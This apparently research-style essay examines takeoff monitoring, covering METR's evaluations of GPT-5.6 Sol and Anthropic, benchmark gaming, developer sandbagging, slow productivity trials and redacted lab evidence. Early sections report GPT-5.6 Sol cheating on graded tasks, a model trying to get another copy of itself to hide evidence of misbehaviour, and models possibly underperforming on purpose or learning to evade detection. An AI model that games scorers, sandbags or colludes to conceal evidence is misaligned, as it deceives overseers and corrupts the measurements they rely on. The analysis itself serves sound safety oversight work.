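| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

None of these treatments is satisfactory. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to complete some of those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. At METR's 89-day doubling time for models since 2024, the gap between the estimates of 11.3 and 270 hours equals more than 13 months of progress. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts the model roughly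 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures reliable. It relied instead on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. That was a sensible way to reach a decision. But if evaluators use the trend to interpret an unclear result, they can't also use that result to check whether the trend has changed, which is the purpose of takeoff monitoring.

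This could have happened without OpenAI intending it. When a program grades a model's work in reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for whatever the program accepts, and finding a flaw in the program may be easier than doing the task. METR adds that the cheating rate can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions, so two careful evaluators could give the same model quite different scores.

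The problem affects more than one model. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, on METR's tasks of over eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had first counted as successes. Any cheating that reviewers miss still counts as success, so a later fall in detected cheating would be hard to interpret. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior.

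### Reasons to score low

Under a threshold policy, w may become negative, because a high score on research tasks can oblige a company to delay a release or pay for stricter security. To stay under the threshold, the company in the model above lowers its score mostly by means that barely reduce its capability, because this is easier than slowing its real research. British banks did something similar when they kept lending but moved the loans to where the statistics didn't count them.

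The easiest way for a developer to lower a model's score is to test it with weak tools. An agent's score depends on its scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and check its work. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes a July 2026 paper on a business agent called Leni. The complete system scored 11 percentage points higher than its underlying model on a spreadsheet benchmark and about 15 points higher on GAIA, a test for general AI assistants. Most of the gain came from the scaffold, from passing work to specialist models, and from deciding which model should do what. The paper has one author and covers one system, so the size of the gap may not carry over to research tasks. Even so, a company that reported only the plain model's score could be accurate and still greatly understate the system it could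 build.

Outsiders would struggle to tell a deliberately half-hearted test from a rushed one. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 before its release in 2025, it had little time and used only simple scaffolds. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as expecting that more effort would produce higher scores. Haste can therefore lower a score without anyone intending it. Half-hearted testing is also harder to detect than leaked solutions or exploited scorers, because it produces only a low score, while they leave traces in the training data or the records of a run.

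A model might also underperform deliberately, if it recognized that it was being tested and had learned to prefer a low result.

Developers just above a threshold have the strongest incentive to lower their scores. Suppose, with the same numbers as before, that a developer would lose 10 units by crossing the threshold. Lowering its score by d points would lose it at least 0.4d² units, so hiding is worthwhile whenever the developer is less than 5 points over the line. A developer 20 points over would accept the restrictions. An observer might notice a suspicious cluster of scores just below the threshold if there were hundreds of frontier models, but there are far too few.

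Public benchmarks have some protection against deliberate underperformance, because both customers and regulators see the scores. If the appeal to customers gives a high score a weight of 3 and the threat of restrictions gives it a weight of −2, the net weight is positive and the developer still wants to do well. A test that only a regulator uses lacks this commercial incentive. Outsiders can also rerun a public benchmark with a better scaffold if the company has released the model. Commercial competition therefore gives developers a reason to exaggerate on public benchmarks, but also a reason not to hide what their models can do. For early warning, exaggeration is arguably a better error than underperformance, since a false alarm leads someone to investigate the mistake.

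### When aiming at the test makes models better

A high score can be a correct warning even when the developer has aimed at the benchmark. If the benchmark consists of realistic research tasks, training on such tasks may produce a model that is good at research. In that case, the developer has also made the acceleration of AI research arrive sooner.

Research on strategic classification studies how people adapt to the rules that others use to judge them. It distinguishes gaming, which raises a score without changing what the judge cares about, from improvement, which raises the score by changing it. Suppose a lender favors applicants with several credit cards. An applicant can open two more cards and raise their score without becoming more likely to repay a loan. If the lender instead favors applicants with little debt, an applicant who pays off a debt raises both their score and their chance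 of repaying. The applicant wants the loan in both cases.

In the effort model, this means g can have some real value. If each unit of benchmark-specific effort adds μ units of capability, the developer's true gain is c + μg, while its score still rises by c + λg. With λ = 1, w = 1 and no separate reward for capability, the score rises by 1.25 as before. If μ is zero, the true gain is only 0.25. If μ is 0.5, the true gain is 0.75, or 60% of the rise in score. If μ equals λ, the true gain matches the full rise in score, and the developer has gained five times as much capability as it would have without aiming at the benchmark.

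*How to game the METR plot* objects that METR measures models on the kind of tasks that developers are trying to improve on. That is a fair complaint about a measure of general intelligence, but it matters less for takeoff monitoring, because developers also want these skills for their own research. A model that can debug a training run in METR's test environment can probably help to debug one at the company that built it. The record up to late 2026 also suggests that gaming does not explain most of the rise in scores. If it did, little should have changed inside the labs, but METR found a doubling of pace at Anthropic. The scores as a whole were not a false alarm, though one company's experience can't show how much of any particular score was real.

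Whether training on a benchmark teaches a model the skill being tested depends first on the easiest way to raise the score. Memorizing a public solution is easy and teaches little. When the tasks are new and varied, and the scoring program has few exploitable flaws, learning the skill may be the easiest way left. Evaluators can check this by writing new tasks of the same kind after the model's training has finished. A model that has learned the skill should do about as well on them as on the old ones. This check can miss a model that exploits the scoring program, because the same exploit may work on the new tasks, so someone also has to read what the model did.

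The link between a higher score and faster research also depends on whether the skill extends to parts of research that the benchmark leaves out, such as choosing which ideas to try. AI can really get better at programming while human researchers remain the bottleneck. An observer who then infers faster research from the score is making a mistake, even though the developer hasn't gamed the benchmark, because the old correlation between programming and the rest of research dates from before developers began to train for programming in particular.

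Developers could try to train for research judgment too. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. A program can mark such predictions, so developers can train on them. But a prediction is marked correct when the chosen idea scores higher on benchmarks. If some ideas raise scores without improving models, a system trained this way would learn to prefer those as well, and a developer that relied on it would end up choosing some of them for its research.

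Even improvement without gaming shortens the warning a benchmark gives. If training on research tasks shortened METR's doubling time from 89 days to 60, the delay between 50% and 80% reliability would shrink from about six months to four. The benchmark would be as accurate as before, but decision makers would have two months less to act. With gaming, the score crosses the threshold early and the event comes later than expected, or not at all. People who had prepared for it may then take the next warning less seriously.

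Scores alone may not show for months whether a new model is better at AI research or was only tuned to the benchmark. The clearest test is whether researchers who use the model get more done, but that evidence takes longer to collect.

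## Why measures of real research work arrive late

A new model can't affect measures of real research until researchers have used it. Evaluators then have to record enough of that work to distinguish a real change from chance, check the result and publish it. Meanwhile, AI companies release newer models, so a careful measurement often describes tools that researchers have already replaced.

### METR's developer trials

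METR's trials with programmers illustrate the delay. In the first, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced programmers did 246 jobs on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each job, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

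The trial ran from February to June 2025, and the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They did most of the jobs in February and March (Becker 2025, *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*). The paper came out in July, about four months after most of the jobs were done, which is a short delay for a randomized trial but a long one for AI. By then OpenAI had released o3, whose time horizon was twice that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4. Becker and colleagues warned that newer models might well speed up the same programmers.

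Some of the lag comes before any measurement begins, because people take time to adopt new tools. Only 44% of the programmers had used Cursor, the AI code editor that most of them worked with in the trial, before it began. Even at Anthropic, which makes its own coding tool, Claude took about fifteen months to go from writing a few percent of the merged code to more than 80%, though part of that time was spent waiting for better models. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they took up new AI tools. A model's release date is therefore a poor guide to when its effects should appear in staff output.

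Becker suggests that adoption can be slow because an assistant might have to be right 95% to 99% of the time before a programmer can accept its work without much checking. Handing over half of a job can also backfire if doing the other half requires knowing how the AI did the first.

Collecting the data is expensive as well as slow. The programmers' time on the 246 jobs cost roughly $74,000 at $150 an hour, and the confidence interval for the slowdown still ran from 2% to 39% (METR 2026). Halving its width would take about four times as many jobs. Becker and colleagues also labeled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand and examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. Becker had at first suspected a fault in the experiment. Unexpected results need this kind of checking, so the results that should change people's plans may also take the longest to publish.

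METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who together did more than 800 tasks. On 24 February 2026 it reported that the original group took 18% less time with AI and the new group 4% less. Both confidence intervals included no effect. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and the longest time horizon had more than tripled since the trial began.

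The larger sample didn't settle the question, because AI had become so useful that it disrupted the experiment. Some programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some jobs for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each job took. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. It concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but that the data were only very weak evidence of how much larger.

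METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless states that recent models bring a material speed-up. That is plausible, but the evidence comes more from what programmers told METR than from the randomized comparison, and the first trial had shown how wrong such impressions can be. Trials of this design will probably get slower and more expensive as the effect they measure grows, because people become less willing to work without AI as it improves.

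METR has tried quicker methods. METR (2026) examined 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compared this with the time people had spent. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 to 13. METR published this within weeks, but the comparison relies on a model's guesses about work that nobody did without AI, and it covers only tasks for which people chose to use the tool. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers and published the results within a few months of the first answers.

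| Measurement | When the work happened | Published | Models released in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer trial | February to June 2025 | July 2025 | o3, Claude Opus 4 |
| Second developer trial | From August 2025 | 24 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 |
| Claude Code sessions | January 2026 | 17 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Survey of technical workers | February to April 2026 | 11 May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview |

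Outside review adds further delay. METR (2026) published its comments on Anthropic's February risk report on 8 May and its comments on the August report on 5 November. In May, METR objected that the staff survey behind the February report was too small and that its questions were too coarse and badly framed. The criticism was useful, but it became public about three months after the report.

### How long a change of trend takes to detect

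Determining whether progress has sped up requires a series of measurements, and collecting them can take longer than everything else. A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of the time needed.

Suppose a company produces a new model every Δ years and scores each one on a capabilities index. The scores rise along a line with a known slope until a certain date, after which the slope is steeper by δ points a year. Each score has a random error with a standard deviation of σ points. To estimate δ, an analyst subtracts the old trend from the later scores and fits a straight line to what remains.

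The standard error of a fitted slope is σ divided by the square root of a sum. That sum adds up the squared distance of each model's date from the average date. After T years there are about T/Δ models, and dates spread evenly over T years have a variance of T²/12. The sum is therefore about T³/(12Δ), which gives

standard error ≈ √(12σ²Δ/T³)

If the analyst wants the increase to be z standard errors above zero, then

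T³ = 12z²σ²Δ/δ²

For example, if the error is 3 points, a new model comes out every three months (Δ = 0.25), the slope increases by 15 points a year and z = 2, then T³ is 0.48 and T is about 0.78 years, or nine months. That increase would roughly double the 15.5 points a year that Anthropic estimated for its models before Claude Opus 4.5. After those nine months, the newest model would be about 12 points above the old trend, a level that the company would otherwise have reached nine months later.

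Nine months is only enough for three or four models, so the formula is rough here. By an exact count, the increase is 1.8 standard errors with three models and 2.8 with four. The increase would therefore become clear only with the fourth model, which would arrive between nine months and a year after the change.

| Change to the example | Time to detection |
|---|---|
| None | 9 months |
| Twice as many models (Δ = 0.125) | 7.5 months |
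| Half the error (σ = 1.5) | 6 months |
| Twice the error (σ = 6) | 15 months |
| Half the slope increase (δ = 7.5) | 15 months |
| Stricter test (z = 3) | 12 months |

More frequent models do little to shorten the wait. The wait T depends on the cube root of Δ, the time between models, so halving T would take eight times as many models. Better scores help more, since cutting their error by about two thirds would also halve T.

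The example is generous to the analyst in three ways:

- It treats the earlier slope as known. If the analyst had to estimate it from 19 months of equally noisy scores, the wait would grow by only about two weeks.
- It treats the date of the change as known. An analyst who searches the data for the most impressive breakpoint will find false accelerations more often than the test suggests, and guarding against this requires a stricter test.
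- It assumes that the errors are independent. Successive models from one company often share training methods and strengths, so if the index happens to favor one, it may favor the next few as well. Three such models contain less information than three unrelated ones.

Two standard errors is also a lenient standard. At nine months, the estimate would fall below that threshold by chance about half the time. Reaching an 80% chance of passing the test would take about a year. But an analyst who knew exactly where the old trend stood at the change, and could rule out a one-off jump, would need only about six months.

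The same arithmetic applies to field measures. To detect that uplift has begun to grow faster, a company that surveys its staff every quarter needs several surveys after the change, and more if the answers are noisy.

METR's assessment of Anthropic took about as long as expected from the calculation. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR analysed internal data for about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, and published about a week later. But the faster period in its analysis began in October 2025, thirteen months before publication. Most of the lag came from waiting for enough models, and a quicker evaluator could have saved only a few weeks. Partial evidence appeared sooner. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more about six weeks earlier.

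### From merged code to research speed

Records of daily work arrive much sooner. In June 2026, before the second quarter was over, Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per person as in earlier years. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) puts the two previous quarters at 2.5 times and 5.8 times. The series is rising quickly enough to see without a statistical test. But it measures the amount of code merged, while the question is how fast the models improve.

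Other figures from the same publication show why a direct reading would be misleading. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* describes a recurring test in which each new model has to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This seventeenfold increase in the speedup over eleven months does not show that Anthropic's research as a whole became seventeen times faster.

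The share of code that Claude writes is no easier to interpret. If Claude writes 80% of the code and people write as much as they did before, output is five times as high. If total output hasn't changed, Claude has only replaced human typing. The share also can't rise above 100%, so it stops being informative well before the effects of AI stop growing.

Kwa tries to convert the eightfold rise into researcher uplift, by which he means the same thing as serial labor acceleration. His simplest formula is

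U = M^β

Here M is the factor by which code output has grown, and β is the share of researchers' time spent coding before AI. The formula assumes that AI helps with nothing else. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The people Kwa asked found 0.5 reasonable for β, but he is unsure of it. The uplift would be 1.9 with β = 0.3 and 4.3 with β = 0.7.

Kwa finds that the estimated uplift depends less on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and planning experiments. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will move their time to the other work, and total code can have grown eightfold only if AI makes coding enormously faster. In one such case, coding becomes 23 times as fast, researchers spend only 17% of their time on it, and uplift is 2.75. If code is a good substitute, they'll spend nearly all their time coding,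 and a speed-up of about four times is enough to explain the same output. Uplift is then about 3.1. Kwa calls the closeness of these estimates a mathematical coincidence, because it holds only when code has grown by a factor near 7.4.

One of the larger doubts is that AI may write more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, programmers with access to AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per job. Adjusting for this with Kwa's middle estimate of 1.83 would reduce the eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold, and his estimate of uplift to roughly 2. He doubts that verbosity explains much of the recent growth, because AI already wrote most of the code when output was 2.5 times its old level.

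People also write code they would never have bothered with before. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one check. Some researchers may also code too much with AI because they enjoy it. Kwa's models assume that people divide their time sensibly, which is probably the weakest assumption in the analysis. Considering all this, he puts uplift from coding agents at about 2.5 times, though he says others at METR disagree.

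More code can also create work for other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of studies of AI-assisted programming, describes data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change rose several times faster. Anthropic's engineers may handle this better than most, but a count of merged lines won't show whether they do.

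Even a correct figure for uplift needs two more conversions to show how much faster AI progress becomes. In this example, eight times the code amounts to an uplift of 2.5 in effective staff speed. Redwood Research's formula, with an exponent of 0.55 on labor and no change in compute, converts that uplift into research that goes about 1.7 times as fast. If better methods account for two thirds of AI progress, the models then improve about 1.4 times as fast. Each step depends on numbers that are partly guesses, and errors in them compound.

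### Working back from doubled progress

Cotra makes the opposite calculation, from METR's finding of doubled progress back to an uplift of about ten.

Cotra first works out how much faster methods must improve. Suppose better methods supplied a share s of the earlier growth in capability, and larger training runs supplied the rest. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve (1 + s)/s times as fast for total growth to double. That is 2.5 times as fast if methods supplied two thirds of the earlier growth and three times if they supplied half, which matches her own estimate of 2.5 to 3. She widens the range to between two and three because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

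She gives labor and experiment compute equal weight, so she squares that range and gets an uplift of four to nine times. Her last step, to about ten, depends on how long the fast pace has lasted. In the past, growth in staff and compute roughly made up for good ideas getting harder to find. At double the pace, good ideas get harder to find sooner, but the company can't hire much faster. So uplift from AI has to keep rising to hold the new pace, and by October it had been rising for several months.

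The uplift needed to double progress depends heavily on how much labor matters. It is about 5.3 with Redwood Research's usual labor exponent, but 3.7 with its alternative of 0.7 and 21 with its alternative of 0.3. These figures leave out Cotra's last step, which would raise all of them. A measured doubling of progress is therefore weak evidence of how productive the staff have become.

Her estimate is also hard to reconcile with Kwa's. His 2.5-fold uplift is for spring 2026 and covers only code, while her tenfold uplift is for October and covers everything. Under his formula, code alone would produce a tenfold uplift only if researchers merged 100 times as much of it as before. Either AI was helping with much more than code by October, or at least one of the estimates is far off. The first is plausible, since researchers also use AI to plan experiments and interpret results. But if a company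 published only its merged code, outsiders couldn't tell which explanation was right.

### The twelvefold polls

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic staff voted with emoji reactions in informal polls on the company's chat system in October. On average, they said Anthropic's best internal model had sped up their work by a factor of about 12. Cotra remarks that this fits her tenfold estimate surprisingly well. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

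METR was right to be cautious. An average can depend on a few very high answers, and people who vote by emoji can see how their colleagues have voted. METR's survey of technical workers gives other reasons for doubt. Respondents estimated both how much faster they worked with AI and how much more valuable their work had become. The median estimate was 3 times for speed, but between 1.4 and 2 times for value. People had started doing jobs that were quick with AI but not worth much. Seven respondents put the increase in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

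The first developer trial suggests a further correction. Its programmers believed they were working about 1.25 times as fast with AI, but they were actually working about 0.84 times as fast as they would have without it, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Anthropic's staff know the tools much better, so their error may be smaller, but nobody has measured it.

Applying that correction anyway reduces 12 to 8, and halving that to account for the difference between speed and value leaves 4. With Redwood Research's usual exponent, an uplift of 4 makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, while the unadjusted 12 would make it about 3 times as fast. METR's own estimate was about 2 times, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. The poll is therefore consistent with METR's estimate but hardly narrows the range.

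The two numbers also have different baselines. The poll asked staff to compare themselves with people working without AI, while METR compared Anthropic's progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when AI already gave some help. Respondents to METR's survey later estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. If Anthropic's staff had a similar advantage then, only the increase in that advantage since then can explain a faster pace.

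The rest of the gap comes from work that AI has not sped up as much. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. That is a gain, but Brinsa points out that an experiment set up in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and that ten quick experiments may all fail. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for a person. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

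Better questions would make such polls more useful without making them much slower. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the staff who do the work. It also wants to survey the same people again. Its respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 2 in March 2026, and forecast a multiple of 2.5 for March 2027. A second survey would show whether their later answers matched that forecast, but checking whether those answers were right would still require an experiment or some other check on the work itself.

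## Who can see evidence from inside a lab, and who can shape it

A company can't easily shift field measures by training a model, but it usually decides which questions to ask, which staff to ask, which records outsiders may see and what to publish. Rewording a survey takes much less work than tuning a model to a benchmark, and outsiders can't rerun a company's survey to check it, as they can with a public benchmark.

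Operational records can change for ordinary engineering reasons. *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic went from merging about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. If a company's agents started splitting their work into smaller changes, the company would merge more of them without getting more done.

A company with many indicators can also choose which to publish, and it can choose a low figure as easily as a high one. If it has ten independent estimates of a true speed-up of 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, the lowest will be about 1.5 on average and the highest about 2.5. Agreeing on the list of indicators in advance would prevent this, but someone outside the company would have to know which indicators exist.

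### The survey of sixteen staff

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was therefore very low. Because the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests, the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, found several faults in it.

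The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%, so even a unanimous "unlikely" couldn't show that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

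The wording may also have nudged people toward low answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input to the decision on ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that brings stricter safeguards. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated the framing a minor issue and recommended more neutral wording.

Five of the 16 respondents at first gave an answer higher than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a no. In fact, after the follow-ups, 15 people put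 the chance below 50% and one didn't answer.

Misreading a question can make the risk look too high or too low. Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk, so it could find only the mistakes that made the risk look too high. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five respondents hard, though it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

The sample was also small. If one in six of Anthropic's researchers had believed the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would have had about a 5% chance of including none of them.

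METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence from outside the company. Its own evaluations suggested that the model couldn't do this kind of research, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Evidence from public use is reassuring, but it comes too late to provide early warning about a model that a company is already using internally.

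METR also thought that Anthropic had asked about the wrong event, because research might speed up enormously without full automation. AI could do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still set the direction. METR recommended that Anthropic report more leading indicators, such as algorithmic efficiency over time and spending on the inputs to AI research.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

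METR had much more direct access to the evidence for its November assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, metrics on different stages of training, compute and headcount figures, records of how staff used AI, Anthropic's own analyses of AI speed-up, and its forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of the access as unprecedented.

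Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa notes. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mainly for data analysis.

Most of the METR team agreed on a doubled pace, which applies to well-specified tasks, but the published estimates vary a good deal:

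| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team |
| Anthropic's capabilities index, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 times (95% interval) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | not a single figure | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times | not given |

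The index is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. Its 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Brinsa reports that changing the assumption about difficulty can put the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR found most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

Such assumptions matter more as benchmarks saturate. On a logistic curve like the one METR uses for time horizons, a rise in success rate from 90% to 95% represents 3.7 times as much extra ability as a rise from 50% to 55%, but a differently shaped curve would give a different ratio. When models get most tasks right, the estimated growth therefore depends heavily on the analyst's choice of curve. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated.

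METR gives two possible explanations for the lower estimate of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If so, Anthropic's own trend would be the better guide to its research, because other companies' scores would reflect more benchmark-specific effort. METR had internal data from only one company, so it couldn't easily tell which explanation was right.

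Although METR had access to internal records, its main public evidence was a benchmark index. Its judgment of "about 2" also relied on other internal evidence, but readers can't see how much that evidence moved the estimate. If saturation or tuning has made the index wrong, METR's work inside the company doesn't correct the error. Anthropic also supplied the scores for the unreleased models, which METR hadn't tried.

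### What the unreleased models showed

METR could date the models Anthropic never released by the day most employees got access, which put them on the same timeline as the public ones.

The extra models helped to distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Suppose Anthropic's index had been rising by 15.5 points a year, the lower rate in the company's earlier analysis. A single jump of 15.5 points on top of that trend would produce a rise of 31 points over a year, and so would a doubled slope. Over the next three months, the index would rise by about 4 points after a single jump and about 8 with a doubled slope. Because the scores are noisy, an analyst needs several later models to detect the difference.

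METR had some of those later models, and Zinner quotes its finding that they "make a permanent slope change look more plausible than a one-time jump". Having them gave METR lead time, since an outsider would have had to wait for Anthropic to release comparable models, and it might never have released some of them.

Growth might also be speeding up continuously. METR saw no clear sign of this in the index, but wrote that other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted, made it more plausible. Within a year or two, a pace that doubled and then held steady would produce very different results from one that kept rising. The redacted evidence might help distinguish the two, so the public can't see some of the most useful evidence for takeoff monitoring.

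### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the faster pace began. It also noted that an unusually slow stretch before then could make the later increase look larger.

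The interviews didn't settle what caused the speed-up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI couldn't yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. But Zinner points out that companies also use compute to run agents and experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers get faster has good reason to buy them more compute to test their ideas. Once he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%.

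Redwood Research's formula, which Tadepalli uses, shows how that could happen. Suppose AI makes the staff 2.5 times as fast, and the company also gives them 2.5 times as much experiment compute as they would otherwise have had. Research then goes 2.5 times as fast. If better methods supply two thirds of progress, overall progress becomes twice as fast. The staff speed-up alone would have made it only about 1.44 times as fast, so AI directly accounts for about 44% of the acceleration.

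Some of the disagreement is about how much of the acceleration to attribute to AI. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had given it more ideas worth testing, AI indirectly caused the acceleration that came from that compute too. But the distinction between AI and compute as causes still matters to anyone who wants to slow the process down, because a limit on research compute would slow it more if Tadepalli's explanation is right. To judge how far he is right about Anthropic, an evaluator would need to know how much its research compute had grown and why.

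METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part of the work midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check might not have answered Tadepalli's question, since that split doesn't show how much compute went to experiments. Anthropic publishes its own snapshot of compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, but METR has not verified the split between capabilities and safety.

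### What Anthropic redacted

Much of METR's best evidence is missing from its public account, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but couldn't describe in public:

- important intermediate measures
- estimates of algorithmic progress
- details of bottlenecks and forecasts

METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also missing. Cotra works at METR but wasn't on the project and hadn't seen the unredacted version, so she had to take this part of the finding on trust, like any other reader.

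METR quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other labs how to go faster. METR did not endorse the company's reason and said that the public had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

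Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, and a report on the dangers of acceleration shouldn't help other companies accelerate. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead. Someone who can't see the evidence can't judge whether a less detailed version would have been safe to publish.

Full publication would have let readers form their own view of how strongly the evidence supported the 80% figure, but it might not have settled the matter. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it.

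Companies had withheld much less from earlier METR reviews:

| METR's work | What the company withheld or could withhold |
|---|---|
| Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) | Details of a checklist, long extracts from the model's reasoning and some background to an interim report |
| Review of Anthropic's first sabotage risk report (October 2025) | Fairly small technical details in Anthropic's report, about training and differences between models |
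| Review of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sabotage risk report (March 2026) | Five passages in Anthropic's report |
| Review of Anthropic's February risk report (May 2026) | No redactions from METR's review, though Anthropic could have vetoed its publication |
| Assessment of acceleration at Anthropic (November 2026) | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Sato, who worked on the GPT-5 evaluation, said its redactions did not affect METR's conclusions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR judged that Anthropic had struck a reasonable balance between competition and transparency. At METR's request, Anthropic had summarized some missing information about differences between its models. In March, Anthropic labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR (2026) mostly accepted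 those labels.

The subject of the November assessment probably explains much of the difference. A company can show that a model is too unreliable to sabotage anything by describing the model's mistakes, which are of little use to a competitor. But it may have to describe which methods worked and what still holds the work back to show why its research has sped up. Better takeoff monitoring will therefore keep producing evidence that companies don't want to publish.

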